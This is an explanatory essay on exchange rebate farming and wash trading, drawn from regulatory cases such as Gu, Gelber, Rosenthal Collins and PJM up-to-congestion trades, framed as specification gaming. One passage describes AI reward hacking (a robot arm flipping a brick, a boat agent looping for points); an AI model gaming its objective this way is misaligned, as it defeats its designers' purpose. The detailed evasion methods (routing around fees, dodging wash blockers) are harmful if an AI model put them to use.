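# Rebate farming and wash trading as real-world specification gaming by profit-seeking algorithms

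## Why exchanges pay traders, and what it means to game the payment

Rebate farming is trading mainly to collect the payments that an exchange offers for trading. Exchanges offer these payments to attract traders, because a market with few traders is of little use. But the payment has to depend on something the exchange can count, such as the number of contracts a firm trades in a month, and a trader can sometimes raise that count without contributing anything to the market. The most direct method is the wash trade, in which someone buys and sells the same thing at the same price and ends up holding what they held before.

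Gaming a payment rule is an example of what artificial intelligence researchers call specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal terms of its objective but defeats the purpose behind it. Many of the researchers' examples come from simulated robots and video games. Trading cases involve real money, a written payment rule and, often, a regulator's account of who did what. How closely they match the AI examples depends a good deal on whether a person or an algorithm found the loophole, and in markets it has often been a person.

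### Order books, makers and takers

Many exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Suppose a share's book holds four orders. One trader offers to sell 100 shares at $10.02 and another offers 300 at $10.05. One buyer bids $10.00 for 200 shares and another bids $9.97 for 400. Nothing trades, because the highest bid and the lowest offer are two cents apart, a gap known as the bid-ask spread. Then a fifth trader wants to buy 300 shares immediately. She gets 100 at $10.02 and 200 at $10.05, so she pays an average of $10.04. The cheapest remaining offer is now $10.05, and the spread has grown to five cents.

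The two sellers were makers because their orders were already waiting on the book. The buyer was the taker because her order came later and traded against theirs. Her 300 shares count as volume, the amount already traded in a period. Liquidity is how much someone can trade now and how close to the current price, and her purchase reduced it. Kalshi (2026), a US exchange for contracts on events and on cryptocurrency prices, describes volume as backward looking and liquidity as forward looking. Over months the two tend to rise together, since a deep book attracts customers. Because of this, and because volume is far easier to count, it is tempting to use volume as a stand-in for liquidity.

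Makers run a risk by waiting. If news breaks that the invented share is worth $10.20, a fast taker will buy at $10.05 before the maker can withdraw the offer. In a busy market, the maker can recover such losses from the spread on ordinary trades. A new or thin market has few ordinary trades, so it attracts fewer makers, spreads stay wide, and customers stay away. Kalshi (2021) described something close to this in an emergency rule filing. After it required an affiliated company to stop trading on the exchange, spreads kept widening and volume in the most liquid contracts fell. The mechanism is an ordinary one, though Kalshi had a reason to stress the harm, since the filing concerned the authority of such an affiliate to trade.

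Stock exchanges pay makers out of the fees they charge takers. Guedj and Zhang, in a paper for the consultancy Bates White, trace the arrangement to Island, an electronic trading venue that adopted it in 1997 to compete with Nasdaq. By 2018, seven of the thirteen US stock exchanges paid makers a rebate, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If takers pay 25 cents per 100 shares and makers receive 20, then on the 300-share trade above, the buyer pays 75 cents, the sellers share 60, and the exchange keeps 15.

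If one person had been on both sides of that trade, he would have paid 75 cents, collected 60 and lost 15. A plain maker-taker schedule therefore gives traders no reason to trade with themselves. They have a reason only when the payment for a trade exceeds its total cost: the exchange's fees, any loss on the price, and the risk of holding a position in the meantime.

### Four payment rules

An incentive program is any published scheme under which an exchange pays for trading, quoting or volume. It measures and rewards a proxy for what the exchange wants. The programs in the documented cases follow four rules.

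The oldest and simplest payment is a rebate, in money or fee credit, for each qualifying trade. The exchange wants a supply of orders that other people can trade against, and it uses the number of completed trades as a proxy. Maker-taker pricing is one version. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, described another in *In the Matter of Rosenthal Collins Capital Markets LLC* (2017). The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) gave fee credits to firms that agreed to quote prices for bundles of interest-rate futures, with larger credits for bundles that extended further into the future.

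An exchange can instead set aside a reward pool, a fixed sum that it divides among participants in proportion to some measured activity. The proxy is each trader's share of that activity, usually volume, and the goal is a busier market with more accurate prices. Kalshi wrote in a filing for its *Volume Incentive Program* (2024) that it aimed to "encourage trading, increase volume and enhance pricing efficiency." Volume was thus both the proxy and a stated aim, so even a sham trade would have served part of the program's declared purpose. On the program's help page, Kalshi gave the example of a $1,000 pool from which a trader with 10% of the volume received $100. Because rewards were capped at half a cent per contract, earning $100 took at least 20,000 contracts. Kalshi filed to end the program no earlier than 13 October 2026 and gave no reason, according to BigGo Finance's *Kalshi to End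 Volume Rewards as CFTC Reviews $5 Billion in Ether Trades* (2026).

Crypto exchanges and marketplaces for NFTs (tokens that record ownership of a digital item such as an image) have paid traders in tokens that the platforms issue themselves. They again use trading volume as a proxy, this time for attracting users who will keep trading there after the tokens stop. Issuing a token costs the platform almost nothing. Its value to the trader depends on its market price, so the incentive can grow or shrink from day to day even if the rule stays the same.

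Under the remaining rule, an exchange pays firms a fee for standing quotes, whether or not anybody trades against them. The exchange wants customers to be able to trade at a fair price when they arrive, and its proxy for this is how long a firm keeps orders of a set size and spread on the book. In an example from Kalshi, a firm earns $100,000 a month for keeping a bid and an offer of at least $5,000 each on the book, no more than 0.1% apart, for 95% of every hour. Kalshi argues that such a fee gives firms no reason to wash trade, because it doesn't reward volume. That is true of the formula, but Kalshi made the argument in its own defence after people on social media accused it of inflated volume in ether futures. BigGo Finance reports that the CFTC is reviewing more than $5 billion of those trades. Kalshi denies that they were wash trades.

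Real programs often mix these rules, which can create a motive that neither rule creates alone. CFTC staff warned exchanges about one such design in an August 2026 letter, writing that steep tiers and threshold bonuses "can encourage participants to trade solely to reach volume targets" (quoted in O'Boyle (2026), *CFTC Says Some Prediction Market Incentive Programs Are 'Substantially Deficient'*). Suppose the 20-cent maker rebate rises to 22 cents on all of a firm's maker volume for the month once that volume reaches 10 million shares. A firm at 9.9 million could trade the last 100,000 shares with itself. At the earlier fees, it would lose $50 on those trades but gain $2,000 in higher rebates.

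### Where wash trading and rebate farming overlap

The US Commodity Exchange Act forbids wash sales. In *Wilson v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2003), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit listed the elements as a purchase and a sale, of the same delivery month of the same futures contract, at the same or a similar price. The commission must also prove that the trader intended to avoid a real position, meaning one exposed to market risk and price competition. It can infer that intent from how the trader arranged the orders, without finding an explicit agreement. CME Group's guidance on its own rule adds that the accounts on the two sides must have the same or common owners. Intent separates a wash trade from a self-trade, in which both sides belong to one owner but the orders may have matched by accident.

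This test makes no reference to rebates, and the trades in *Wilson* earned none. The food division of Mitsubishi, the Japanese trading company, had fallen short of its profit target for the first half of its fiscal year. Its manager placed simultaneous orders in Minneapolis to buy and to sell 500 wheat spreads, packages in which a trader buys one delivery month and sells another. The exchange gave traders wide discretion over how to price the two halves of a spread, so Mitsubishi could buy the September contract at the day's low and sell it at the day's high. That produced a large paper profit in September and a matching loss in December. Eleven such transactions left Mitsubishi's net position unchanged and lost it $20,263, but they gave it a profit in the accounting period where it needed one. The court upheld the CFTC's finding that Donald Wilson, the floor broker who filled the orders,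 had knowingly taken part in wash sales.

Two traders at Rosenthal Collins, a proprietary trading firm in Chicago, made wash trades solely to farm rebates. The CFTC found that the two, who worked in different countries, passed orders for one contract back and forth at the same price for minutes at a time in a lightly traded part of CME's market. Neither made or lost anything on the price, and one of them called it "risk-free volume." The firm paid a $5 million penalty for this and two related methods, without admitting or denying the findings.

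Traders can also farm rebates without wash trading. The SEC (2016) sanctioned the brothers Behruz and Shahryar Afshar and their former broker, Richard Kenny, for "spoofing" to collect rebates from an options exchange. They too settled without admitting or denying the findings. The enforcement staff had alleged that they displayed small orders they did not mean to trade, to draw other people into trading against their hidden orders, which then earned the maker's rebate. By that account, the options really changed hands with outsiders, and the deception was in how the men attracted those trades.

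A milder practice falls outside both categories. Gensler (2023), then chair of the SEC, described smaller brokers who send their orders through a handful of the largest brokers to capture higher rebates. The large brokers charge for the service and count the extra volume towards better tiers of their own. The trades may all be genuine and wanted by the customers, but the volume that sets a large broker's tier no longer measures the business it brought in itself.

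### Specification gaming, and its parts on an exchange

*Specification gaming*, by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at the AI company DeepMind, gives the standard definition of the term, which is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome." In one of the paper's examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The arm flipped the red brick over instead. In another, a program playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle through the same blocks for ever instead of finishing the race. The definition also covers people, such as a student who copies a classmate's homework. Specification gaming by a system trained to maximize a reward signal is usually called reward hacking.

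In every such case, a designer has a purpose, picks a proxy for it, and writes a payment rule or reward function based on that proxy. An optimizer then looks for the most reward the rule will yield. In the boat race, the proxy was green blocks and the purpose was a fast finish. In the Rosenthal Collins case, the designer was CME, the proxy was volume in the bundles, and the purpose was presumably a market in which outsiders could trade them. The optimizer was the firm together with its traders. The firm had told one trader to generate set amounts of rebates each month, enough to cover all its fees in that family of contracts. Two traders who pass a contract back and forth increase the proxy without serving the purpose, much as the boat did.

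The comparison with AI is imperfect because an exchange's rules include a ban on wash trades as well as a payment formula. A trader who breaks the ban has not satisfied the literal terms of the rules as a whole, and one could fairly call that fraud rather than specification gaming. The comparison holds if "literal terms" means only the formula that computes the payment, since that formula credited the trades until somebody intervened.

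A trader's motive is a poor guide to whether it is gaming the rebate. A firm that quotes tight prices all day only because of the rebate still supplies the liquidity the exchange wanted to buy. This is rebate farming by the definition above, but it isn't gaming. The test is whether the market received the liquidity, which can be a matter of degree. Krakovna and colleagues similarly place machines' unexpected solutions on a spectrum from welcome to perverse, and know of no objective way to tell the two apart. They also blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm, and expect a stronger optimizer to find loopholes that a weaker one would miss.

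CFTC staff reason in a similar way without using the term. In an August letter, they ask exchanges to identify the trading behaviour each incentive may encourage and to build surveillance around it, according to *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026). The letter creates no new obligations, according to *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope* (Chmiel, 2026). On 3 December 2026 the CFTC proposed binding standards for incentive programs, which are open for comment and not yet in force, according to *CFTC proposes new retail investor protections rule* (CoinLab, 2026).

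The word "algorithm" can refer to three different optimizers. The first is a fixed program, which follows instructions a person wrote, so any exploit in it is either that person's idea or a mistake. The second is a learning system, which adjusts its behaviour according to what is rewarded and may find an exploit nobody had thought of. The third, in loose usage, is a firm whose staff look for loopholes and whose software then exploits them at speed. The boat was a learning system. Rosenthal Collins was a firm using software, and the CFTC found that its traders had discovered each exploit. Mitsubishi's managers used only a telephone, and they told their broker what the trades were for, which made intent easy to establish. With a learning system, there may be no such conversation to use as evidence of intent.

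## Rebates paid per trade: trading with oneself for the credit

Trading with oneself loses money on a plain maker-taker schedule. If an options exchange pays makers $0.40 per contract and charges takers $0.50, each self-traded contract costs the trader 10 cents.

US regulators have nevertheless pursued several people and firms for making money this way. These traders could profit because the amounts that reached their accounts differed from the simple maker-taker calculation above.

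### When a self-trade makes money

The profit on a contract traded with oneself is the rebates the trader receives on its two sides, minus the fees and other costs the trader pays. These amounts can differ from the exchange's published rates because most people trade through a broker, which may pass on the exchange's fees and rebates in full, in part or not at all.

The 10-cent loss therefore becomes a gain if someone else, such as the trader's broker or a firm behind the broker, pays the 50-cent taker fee. The trader then keeps his 40-cent rebate and owes only commission. The exchange's accounts look normal, since it still collects 50 cents and pays out 40.

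A volume threshold can also turn the loss into a gain. For example, an exchange might pay a bonus of $0.10 a contract on a firm's whole monthly volume if that volume reaches 100,000 contracts, while each contract the firm trades with itself costs it $0.50. If the firm has traded 95,000 contracts as the month ends, it can reach the threshold by trading 5,000 more with itself, at a cost of $2,500. Because the bonus also covers the 95,000 contracts it has already traded, the firm receives $10,000, or $2 for each wash contract, and comes out $7,500 ahead.

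How far the firm can be from the threshold and still profit depends on the size of the bonus:

| Contracts traded so far | Wash contracts needed | Cost at $0.50 each | Bonus | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95,000 | 5,000 | $2,500 | $10,000 | $7,500 gain |
| 90,000 | 10,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 gain |
| 80,000 | 20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | break-even |
| 70,000 | 30,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 loss |

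In general, a firm that is *s* contracts short of a threshold of *T* contracts profits from filling the gap with wash trades whenever *cs* is less than *bT*, where *c* is the cost of a wash contract and *b* is the bonus per contract. The example assumes that a self-trade counts once towards the firm's volume. If the exchange counts the purchase and the sale separately, each wash contract counts twice and the firm needs only 2,500 of them.

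A firm that wash trades to reach a volume threshold has good reason to stop there, because the 100,001st contract earns 10 cents and still costs 50. It also has reason to wait until late in the month, when it knows how close its ordinary trading has brought it to the threshold.

### When somebody else pays the taker fee

In September 2021 the SEC sued two friends, Suyun Gu and Yong Lee, over thousands of options trades they had made with themselves between February and April of that year. Gu ran a business reselling nutritional supplements, and Lee worked for it as a contractor. Gu had worked briefly as a developer of trading systems, but as far as the SEC (2021) knew, he had made only one options trade in the previous eleven years.

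The opportunity came from a difference in how retail brokers handle exchange fees and rebates. Some pass the exchange's taker fees and maker rebates through to their customers. Others send customers' orders to a wholesale market maker, a large trading firm that either takes the other side itself or forwards the order to an exchange. If it forwards the order, the wholesaler pays the taker fee or collects the rebate, and the customer usually does neither. A person with an account at each kind of broker can place the waiting order through the first to collect the rebate and send the second order through the other to avoid the fee.

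According to the SEC's complaint, Gu worked this out from a congressional hearing on 18 February 2021, where a broker's chief executive told the House Financial Services Committee that his firm had "pioneered commission free and zero contract fee options trading." The SEC did not name the firm, but *SEC uncovers alleged $1 million meme stock fraud scheme* (Baker and Robinson, 2021) identified it as Robinhood and the executive as Vlad Tenev. Gu opened an account there the next day, began testing the idea with small trades, and told Lee about it by phone.

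The exchange where most of the trades took place charged takers 50 cents per contract and paid makers up to 53, adding three cents of its own to attract orders. A firm that received the full rebate could have made three cents a contract by trading with itself, before other costs. Gu's first broker kept 10 cents of the rebate and passed on 43, so he would have lost seven cents a contract if he had also paid the taker fee. He avoided that fee by sending the taking order through Robinhood.

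The complaint describes one sequence of trades second by second. On 4 March 2021, Gu used an account that received rebates to offer 500 put options on Rocket Companies for sale. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, in this case $5, until a set date. Rocket's shares closed that day at $26.86, so the options were worth very little. Eight seconds after making the offer, Gu sent an order from his Robinhood account to buy 500 of the same options. The orders matched, and the rebate account earned $215. He then reversed the trade, again placing the waiting order in the rebate account, and earned another $215. The sequence took 35 seconds and left neither account with a new position.

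Most of Gu's $215 rebate came from the wholesaler that forwarded the first Robinhood order. At the exchange's rates, the wholesaler owed $250 in taker fees. The exchange added $15, Gu's rebate-paying broker kept $50, and the rest went to Gu.

The method needed options that nobody else wanted to trade. If an outsider had traded against Gu's waiting order, he would have been left with a position. If the wholesaler had taken the other side of his second order, that order would never have reached the exchange to meet the first. Gu and Lee therefore chose puts with strike prices far below the market on "meme stocks", shares such as GameStop and AMC that social-media users were then promoting. They expected few people to want puts on shares that so many were buying, and the SEC said that wholesalers generally had no interest in trading against such orders. The exchange's rebate was meant to attract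 orders for other people to trade against, but Gu picked contracts in which they were least likely to do so.

He testified that maker-taker fees exist "to promote liquidity on that particular exchange", and admitted that he was trying to trade against himself and had no intention of providing liquidity. Software played only a small part in the scheme. Gu came up with the idea of taking both sides of the trade, and he and Lee switched on a broker's routing feature that sent each order to whichever exchange offered the highest maker rebate, which was almost always the same one.

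In the first round, which lasted two weeks, Gu traded about 2.6 million contracts with himself, received at least $1,121,000 in rebates and kept at least $490,346 after commissions and certain fees. That works out to 43 cents in rebates, 24 cents in costs and 19 cents in profit per contract. If he had also paid a 50-cent taker fee, he would have lost 31 cents per contract.

On 4 March both brokers froze the men's accounts because they suspected wash trading. Lee stopped, but Gu opened an account at another broker that passed on rebates, and over the following weeks he borrowed the accounts of a relative, a friend and an acquaintance. He accessed each borrowed account through a separate virtual private server so that the orders seemed to come from different computers. When the new broker asked about his strategy, he said he aimed to open and close trades at the same price "and profit from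 the rebates." This accurately described rebate farming but left out that he was on both sides of the trades. He continued until the middle of April. Baker and Robinson quote the SEC's statement that Gu admitted to wash trading even after he received its subpoena, and that he said he might use the strategy again.

Over both rounds, the SEC counted about 11,430 wash trades by Gu, covering 2.9 million contracts, which brought him at least $1.37 million in rebates and a net gain of at least $668,671. It counted about 2,360 by Lee, covering 405,000 contracts, which produced at least $174,000 in rebates but a net gain of only $51,334. The SEC (2021) also alleged in its announcement of the case that the trades distorted the recorded volume in some options and drew other traders into otherwise illiquid contracts. If so, the rebates brought in some real trading, but from people responding to false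 activity.

Lee settled his case without admitting or denying the allegations. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Final Judgment as to Defendant Yong Lee* (2021) required him to give up his $51,334 gain, with $515 in interest, and to pay a $25,000 penalty. Gu fought his case. He had told SEC staff that wash trading was illegal only if the trader meant to manipulate the market or create a false one. Perera's *SEC Wins Suit Against Trader Who Reaped 'Maker-Taker' Fees* (2024) reported that the judge ruled for the SEC without a trial on 6 September 2024, finding no material facts in dispute.

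According to Investment Executive's *Market manipulation*, the ruling covered all the SEC's claims. The court found that Gu had made more than 11,000 wash trades to generate rebates and had gone to great lengths to hide them. It later ordered him to pay $1.3 million, made up of $621,000 in gains, an equal penalty and interest. The core of the case against Gu is therefore a court finding, while the claims against Lee are still allegations, which were settled. The account of how Gu got the idea comes from the SEC's complaint.

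### A threshold the traders could not reach honestly

Gelber Group, a proprietary trading firm in Chicago, wash traded to reach the trading volume required for a fee refund. The CFTC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Gelber Group, LLC* (2013), describes a program run by IntercontinentalExchange (ICE), which then listed futures on the Russell indexes of US shares. Futures on the Russell 2000 traded actively, but three contracts based on the Russell 1000 were thinly traded. ICE agreed to refund a firm's fees on all its Russell futures, including those on the Russell 2000, if the firm traded set volumes of the three thinly traded contracts each month.

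ICE's program could create a stronger incentive than the 100,000-contract example. In that example, the threshold limited the bonus to 10 cents on each of 100,000 contracts. ICE's refund depended on how much the firm traded in Russell futures generally, so a firm with a large business in the Russell 2000 could afford to spend a great deal to reach a modest volume in the Russell 1000. The CFTC did not publish the volumes or the value of the refunds, so Gelber's actual margin is unknown.

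A Gelber executive arranged for the firm to join the program and asked Martin Lorenzen, who managed a trading group, to pick traders for it. The executive and Lorenzen agreed to divide the rebates between the firm and Lorenzen. Lorenzen chose two senior traders and told them exactly how many contracts they had to trade. The traders struggled to reach that volume profitably because so few other people traded the Russell 1000 contracts. Lorenzen then directed them to trade opposite each other until they reached it.

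The two traders could have met the same target honestly by offering outsiders attractive prices in the thin contracts, accepting a loss on those trades, and treating the refund as compensation. ICE's money would then have bought better prices for its customers. Trading with each other earned the same refund without that loss. The thin market made the honest trades expensive, and it also made it easier for the two traders' orders to match with each other. Gu similarly looked for options that no one else would trade.

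Lorenzen also had a programmer in his group write a program that automatically entered matching orders from the two traders' computers. In its announcement, the CFTC (2013) said he did this to avoid relying solely on manual wash sales. The traders used the program every month from at least March to August 2010. The program wash traded for a rebate, but it didn't discover the exploit, because Lorenzen had already thought of it and ordered people to carry it out before he had it automated.

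Gelber paid $750,000, which also settled an unrelated charge that one of its traders had entered Nasdaq futures orders before the market opened and cancelled them before they could trade. The CFTC held Lorenzen liable as the person who controlled the two traders (*In the Matter of Martin A. Lorenzen*, 2013), and he paid $200,000. Gelber and Lorenzen both settled without admitting or denying the findings.

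### Exploit and repair at Rosenthal Collins

Rosenthal Collins took part in CME's program for packs and bundles of Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on the interest rate for dollar deposits held outside the United States. A pack groups four consecutive quarterly contracts and a bundle covers a longer series. Traders can buy or sell either at a single price. A firm qualified for the program's credits by quoting prices for packs and bundles, but under one version of the terms that CME filed with the CFTC, the size of the credits depended on how much the firm traded.

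A trader on both sides of a trade could earn the credit twice. The practice was profitable only if the two credits together exceeded the extra exchange fees, which they evidently did, although the CFTC published neither amount. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2017) puts the credits from self-trades in 2014 and 2015 at $467,554.96. The CFTC counted about 300,000 contracts on which the firm earned rebates through wash trades from early 2013 to July 2015. If the two bodies counted in the same way, the average credit in 2014 and 2015 was at least $1.56 per contract.

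The firm added its own pressure by setting a monthly rebate target for its house rebate trader. The target counted the rebates he brought in, whether or not he supplied liquidity to anybody. He would have missed it in months with little demand from outsiders. The CFTC (2017) said in announcing the case that he traded against himself to reach the desired rebates "apart from actual market conditions." It did not find that anyone told him to wash trade, whereas in Gelber the manager gave the order.

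Rosenthal Collins had software meant to block wash trades, but the trader discovered that he could avoid it by entering his orders through two different servers. He could then buy and sell the same product and collect credits on both sides. The firm's compliance staff did not detect this. CME told the firm about the trades in early 2013, but Rosenthal Collins did not have systems that could fully prevent them until the autumn. He kept generating rebates with wash trades until the firm fixed the flaw.

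A few months later, in early 2014, two of the firm's traders began exchanging the one-contract orders described in the previous section. The CFTC treated these trades as wash sales, although it did not find that the traders had agreed on them beforehand or that either knew for certain who was on the other side. Each could infer who it was, because only someone else collecting the rebate would have a reason to trade that way. The two could therefore cooperate without communicating.

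The wash blocker no longer prevented the self-trading, and this time CME changed how it calculated the payment. In the spring of 2014 it told Rosenthal Collins that it would exclude trades between traders at the same firm before working out the credits. The self-trading stopped abruptly. This is good evidence of motive, and better than the traders' own explanations, because CME had removed the credit and changed nothing else about the market. If the trades had served another purpose, at least some of them should have continued.

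The repair also left the firm short of rebates for the rest of that spring. Then Brandon Elsasser, another trader at the firm, joined the program. According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of Brandon Elsasser* (2017), he discovered that a feature of CME's matching engine, the software that pairs buyers with sellers, let him match his own orders without detection.

When a trader orders a pack or bundle, the matching engine first looks for an opposite order for the identical package. If it finds none, it can break the package into individual contracts or smaller spreads and fill each separately. This is called implied matching, and its legitimate use is to let a customer who wants an unusual combination trade with people who want only the pieces.

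Elsasser placed orders on one side of the market for butterflies, packages of two opposite spreads that share a middle month. On the other side, he placed orders for spreads that contained the same underlying contracts. Because the orders were for different products, neither the firm's wash blocker nor CME detected that he was trading with himself. The engine broke the packages into their parts and matched them with one another, and CME paid credits on the resulting volume.

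CME's new rule already covered these trades in substance. It excluded matches within a single firm, and Elsasser was trading with himself inside a single firm. What failed was the identification of such matches when they arrived in a different form. A designer can therefore choose a sound principle for withholding payment and still pay out, if the system that applies the principle relies on something narrower, such as whether two orders are for the same product. (A later section takes up what makes a rule proof against wash trading.)

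Elsasser used this method from July 2014 until July 2015, when a regulatory inquiry brought it to the firm's attention. He earned more credits than his group owed in Eurodollar fees. The credits could only offset such fees, which might have limited the exploit, but he distributed the surplus among other traders and the firm's house account, where it could offset their fees too.

Elsasser was new to the program when he found his method, so the sequence was not the work of one persistent trader alone. The firm wanted rebates throughout, and after each repair someone there found another way to get them. One firm's history is thin evidence for a general pattern, but here the repairs stopped the trades they targeted without removing the incentive to make them. The three methods together accounted for more than 8,000 wash transactions. Traders found all three, while the software involved, from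 the wash blocker to the matching engine, only followed its rules.

None of the three came to light through the firm's own compliance work. In its guidance, CME tells participants in programs with volume thresholds to take active steps to prevent trades between accounts with common owners, and recommends software for this. This leaves part of the checking to the firm that receives the rebates. Rosenthal Collins had such software in 2013, but it failed to stop the house rebate trader.

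The firm paid the CFTC's $5 million penalty. In a separate settlement with CME, it returned the $467,554.96 in credits and paid a further $250,000. Elsasser paid $200,000, and the CFTC acknowledged his significant cooperation. None of the settlements included an admission.

The profit calculation should also include penalties like these, multiplied by the chance of having to pay them. If a trader keeps the gain when nobody notices, and otherwise returns it and pays an equal amount on top, as the court ordered Gu to do, the scheme breaks even when the chance of being caught is one in two. Rosenthal Collins paid fines of more than eleven times the credits that CME identified, which would lower the break-even chance to about one in twelve. The true figure would be somewhat higher because the CFTC's penalty also covered trades from 2013. Whether either penalty would deter other traders depends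 on how often exchanges and regulators catch this conduct, which the settled cases can't show because they include only traders who were caught.

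## A fixed pool shared by volume: offsetting trades in the PJM electricity market

Gelber's traders had to reach a set volume and gained nothing by exceeding it. Traders who share a reward pool have a reason to keep going, because each extra trade increases their own share and reduces everyone else's. The designer can't pay out more than the pool, but the sham volume can be many times larger than the pool.

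### How much sham volume a pool attracts

Suppose the pool holds *R* dollars and each dollar of volume costs a trader *c* in fees and other charges. If trader *i* trades *vᵢ* and all the traders together trade *V*, trader *i* earns *Rvᵢ/V − cvᵢ*.

An extra dollar of volume costs the trader *c* and raises their payment from the pool by *R(V − vᵢ)/V²*. This gain is less than *R/V* because the extra dollar also increases total volume, which lowers the payment on the trader's existing volume. The trader does best by adding volume until the gain falls to *c*.

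If the *n* traders are identical, each trades *V/n*, and the condition becomes *R(n − 1)/(nV) = c*. Total volume is therefore *V = R(n − 1)/(nc)*. Multiplying by *c* gives the traders' total spending, *R(n − 1)/n*. That leaves *R/n* of the pool as profit, or *R/n²* for each trader.

With a pool of $1 million, a trading cost of 2% and ten traders, total volume comes to $45 million. The ten spend $900,000 between them to win $1 million. Each trades $4.5 million, pays $90,000, receives $100,000 and keeps $10,000. None of them can earn more by changing only their own volume. A trader who raised it to $5 million would receive about $109,900 but pay $100,000, keeping about $9,900. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who studied how much people will spend competing for a prize.

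As more traders join, their total spending approaches the size of the pool and their profits disappear. If anyone can enter, traders will add volume as long as each dollar of it earns more than it costs, so the total rises until *R/V = c*. In the example, that happens at $50 million, regardless of how much of the trading is genuine. If customers who would have traded anyway supply $20 million, wash traders will add the other $30 million. Each further dollar of genuine volume displaces a dollar of wash volume, and once genuine volume exceeds $50 million, wash trading is no longer profitable. A pool is therefore most exposed to wash trading when it is large relative to the market it is meant to build up, which is also when an exchange has the most reason to offer one.

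The genuine customers lose $600,000 to the wash trading. Without it, they would have shared the whole $1 million. With it, they account for only $20 million of the $50 million total, so they receive $400,000. The wash traders collect the rest and spend all of it on charges.

The person who discovers the exploit does much better than this for a while. A single wash trader maximizes profit by adding *√(RG/c) − G* dollars of wash volume to *G* dollars of genuine volume. When *G* is $20 million, the trader adds about $11.6 million and makes a profit of about $135,000. Free entry would eliminate this profit, so the discoverer has a strong reason to keep the exploit secret.

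Crypto platforms have divided pools of their own tokens in this way, as the next section describes. Regulators have documented a pool of this kind in unusual detail in the electricity market, where nobody intended to pay for volume.

### A refund that worked like a reward pool

PJM Interconnection operates the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 US states, from Illinois to North Carolina, and in Washington, DC. Its prices vary by location, partly because power lines have limited capacity. When a line is full, no more cheap power can cross it, and the price on the other side rises. PJM sets prices twice, first in a day-ahead market that schedules power stations for the following day, and then in a real-time market that adjusts for what actually happens.

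An up-to-congestion trade is a bet on how the price gap between two places will change between the day-ahead and real-time markets. The enforcement staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate wholesale electricity, gave an example in a report attached to FERC's *Order to Show Cause and Notice of Proposed Penalty* (2014). A trader offers to pay up to $15 for the price gap between places A and B. The day-ahead gap is $10, so PJM accepts the bid and the trader pays $10. If the real-time gap is $20, the trader receives $20 and gains $10. If it is $5, the trader receives $5 and loses $5. The trader doesn't deliver or receive any electricity. FERC allows these bets because successful ones pull day-ahead prices towards real-time prices, which helps PJM schedule the right power stations.

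PJM's pool of money came from charges for the electricity that power lines lose as heat. Suppose a line loses 1 megawatt-hour (MWh) when it carries 100, and 4 when it carries 200. The average loss at the higher level is 2%, but the line would lose about 4% of one more megawatt-hour. FERC had directed PJM to charge for losses at this higher, marginal rate so that prices would reflect the cost of each additional delivery. On 200 MWh, the charge brings in the value of 8 MWh when the line has lost only 4. PJM therefore collected more than it needed and had to pay out the surplus.

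PJM could not simply refund each member's loss charges, because that would have cancelled the price signal. In September 2009 FERC accepted a formula under which PJM would divide each hour's surplus in proportion to the megawatt-hours that members delivered to customers, exported, or covered with up-to-congestion trades that had paid for transmission. At the time, all up-to-congestion trades had to reserve transmission, the right to send power along a particular route, even though the trader would never send any. A purely financial trade could therefore claim a share of the surplus in proportion to its size.

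The refund had the same form as the pool in the model, with the hourly surplus as *R* and the charges on each megawatt-hour as *c*, although it was not an incentive program. Some participants in the FERC proceeding had warned that the formula would encourage trading for volume alone. Others gave assurances that it would not, and FERC's staff later argued that the commission had approved the formula with those assurances in mind.

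### Two trades that cancel

A trader could collect the credit without betting on anything by pairing a trade from A to B with an equal trade from B to A. Suppose the trader takes 100 MWh in each direction, the gap from A to B is $10 in the day-ahead market and $16 in real time, charges are 90 cents per MWh, and the credit is $1.32. These rates are close to the staff's figures for the summer of 2010, when transmission cost up to 67 cents, other market charges were between 17 and 25 cents, and the average credit was about $1.32.

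| | A to B | B to A | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss on the price gap | +$600 | −$600 | $0 |
| Charges | −$90 | −$90 | −$180 |
| Share of the surplus | +$132 | +$132 | +$264 |
| Result | +$642 | −$558 | +$84 |

The $84 does not depend on the prices at A or B. If the real-time gap had been $50 or zero, the top line would still have cancelled. The result depended on the size of the credit, which averaged about $1.85 in busy hours and 67 cents in quiet ones. At 67 cents, the same pair would have lost $46. A trader therefore only had to forecast whether the credit would exceed the charges.

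In the terms used so far, these were wash trades but not self-trades. Gu's two orders were matched with each other on an exchange, whereas PJM's market settled each half of a trade separately, and the halves cancelled out only in the trader's account.

### How Houlian Chen arrived at the round trip

Houlian Chen, who had a doctorate in power engineering, was the sole employee of his own trading company, HEEP Fund. From 2008 he also traded for a group of investors, with the fund manager Kevin Gates as his main contact. Until late 2009 he made small, cautious bets on price gaps, using models of how prices had moved on similar days.

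In October 2009 he noticed an unfamiliar credit on his PJM statement. From the back payments that came with it, he worked out that the credit would exceed the charges in cold winters and hot summers. By February 2010 he was trading to collect it. That month, according to FERC's staff, the investors' fund lost $382,853 on its trades and charges but received $646,993 in credits.

To collect more, Chen needed volume without the usual risk. He began pairing a trade from A to B with another from B to C, where A and C were neighbouring points whose prices usually moved together. On 30 May 2010, congestion drove up the price on one half of such a pair but not the other, and he lost more than $176,000 in three hours. After that, he made C the same place as A, so that from 1 June the second trade in each pair reversed the first.

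Each change removed some of the trade's exposure to electricity prices, until only the part that earned the credit was left. Chen made all these changes himself. His models helped him forecast prices and credits, but no program searched for the round trip, which he found only after an expensive accident.

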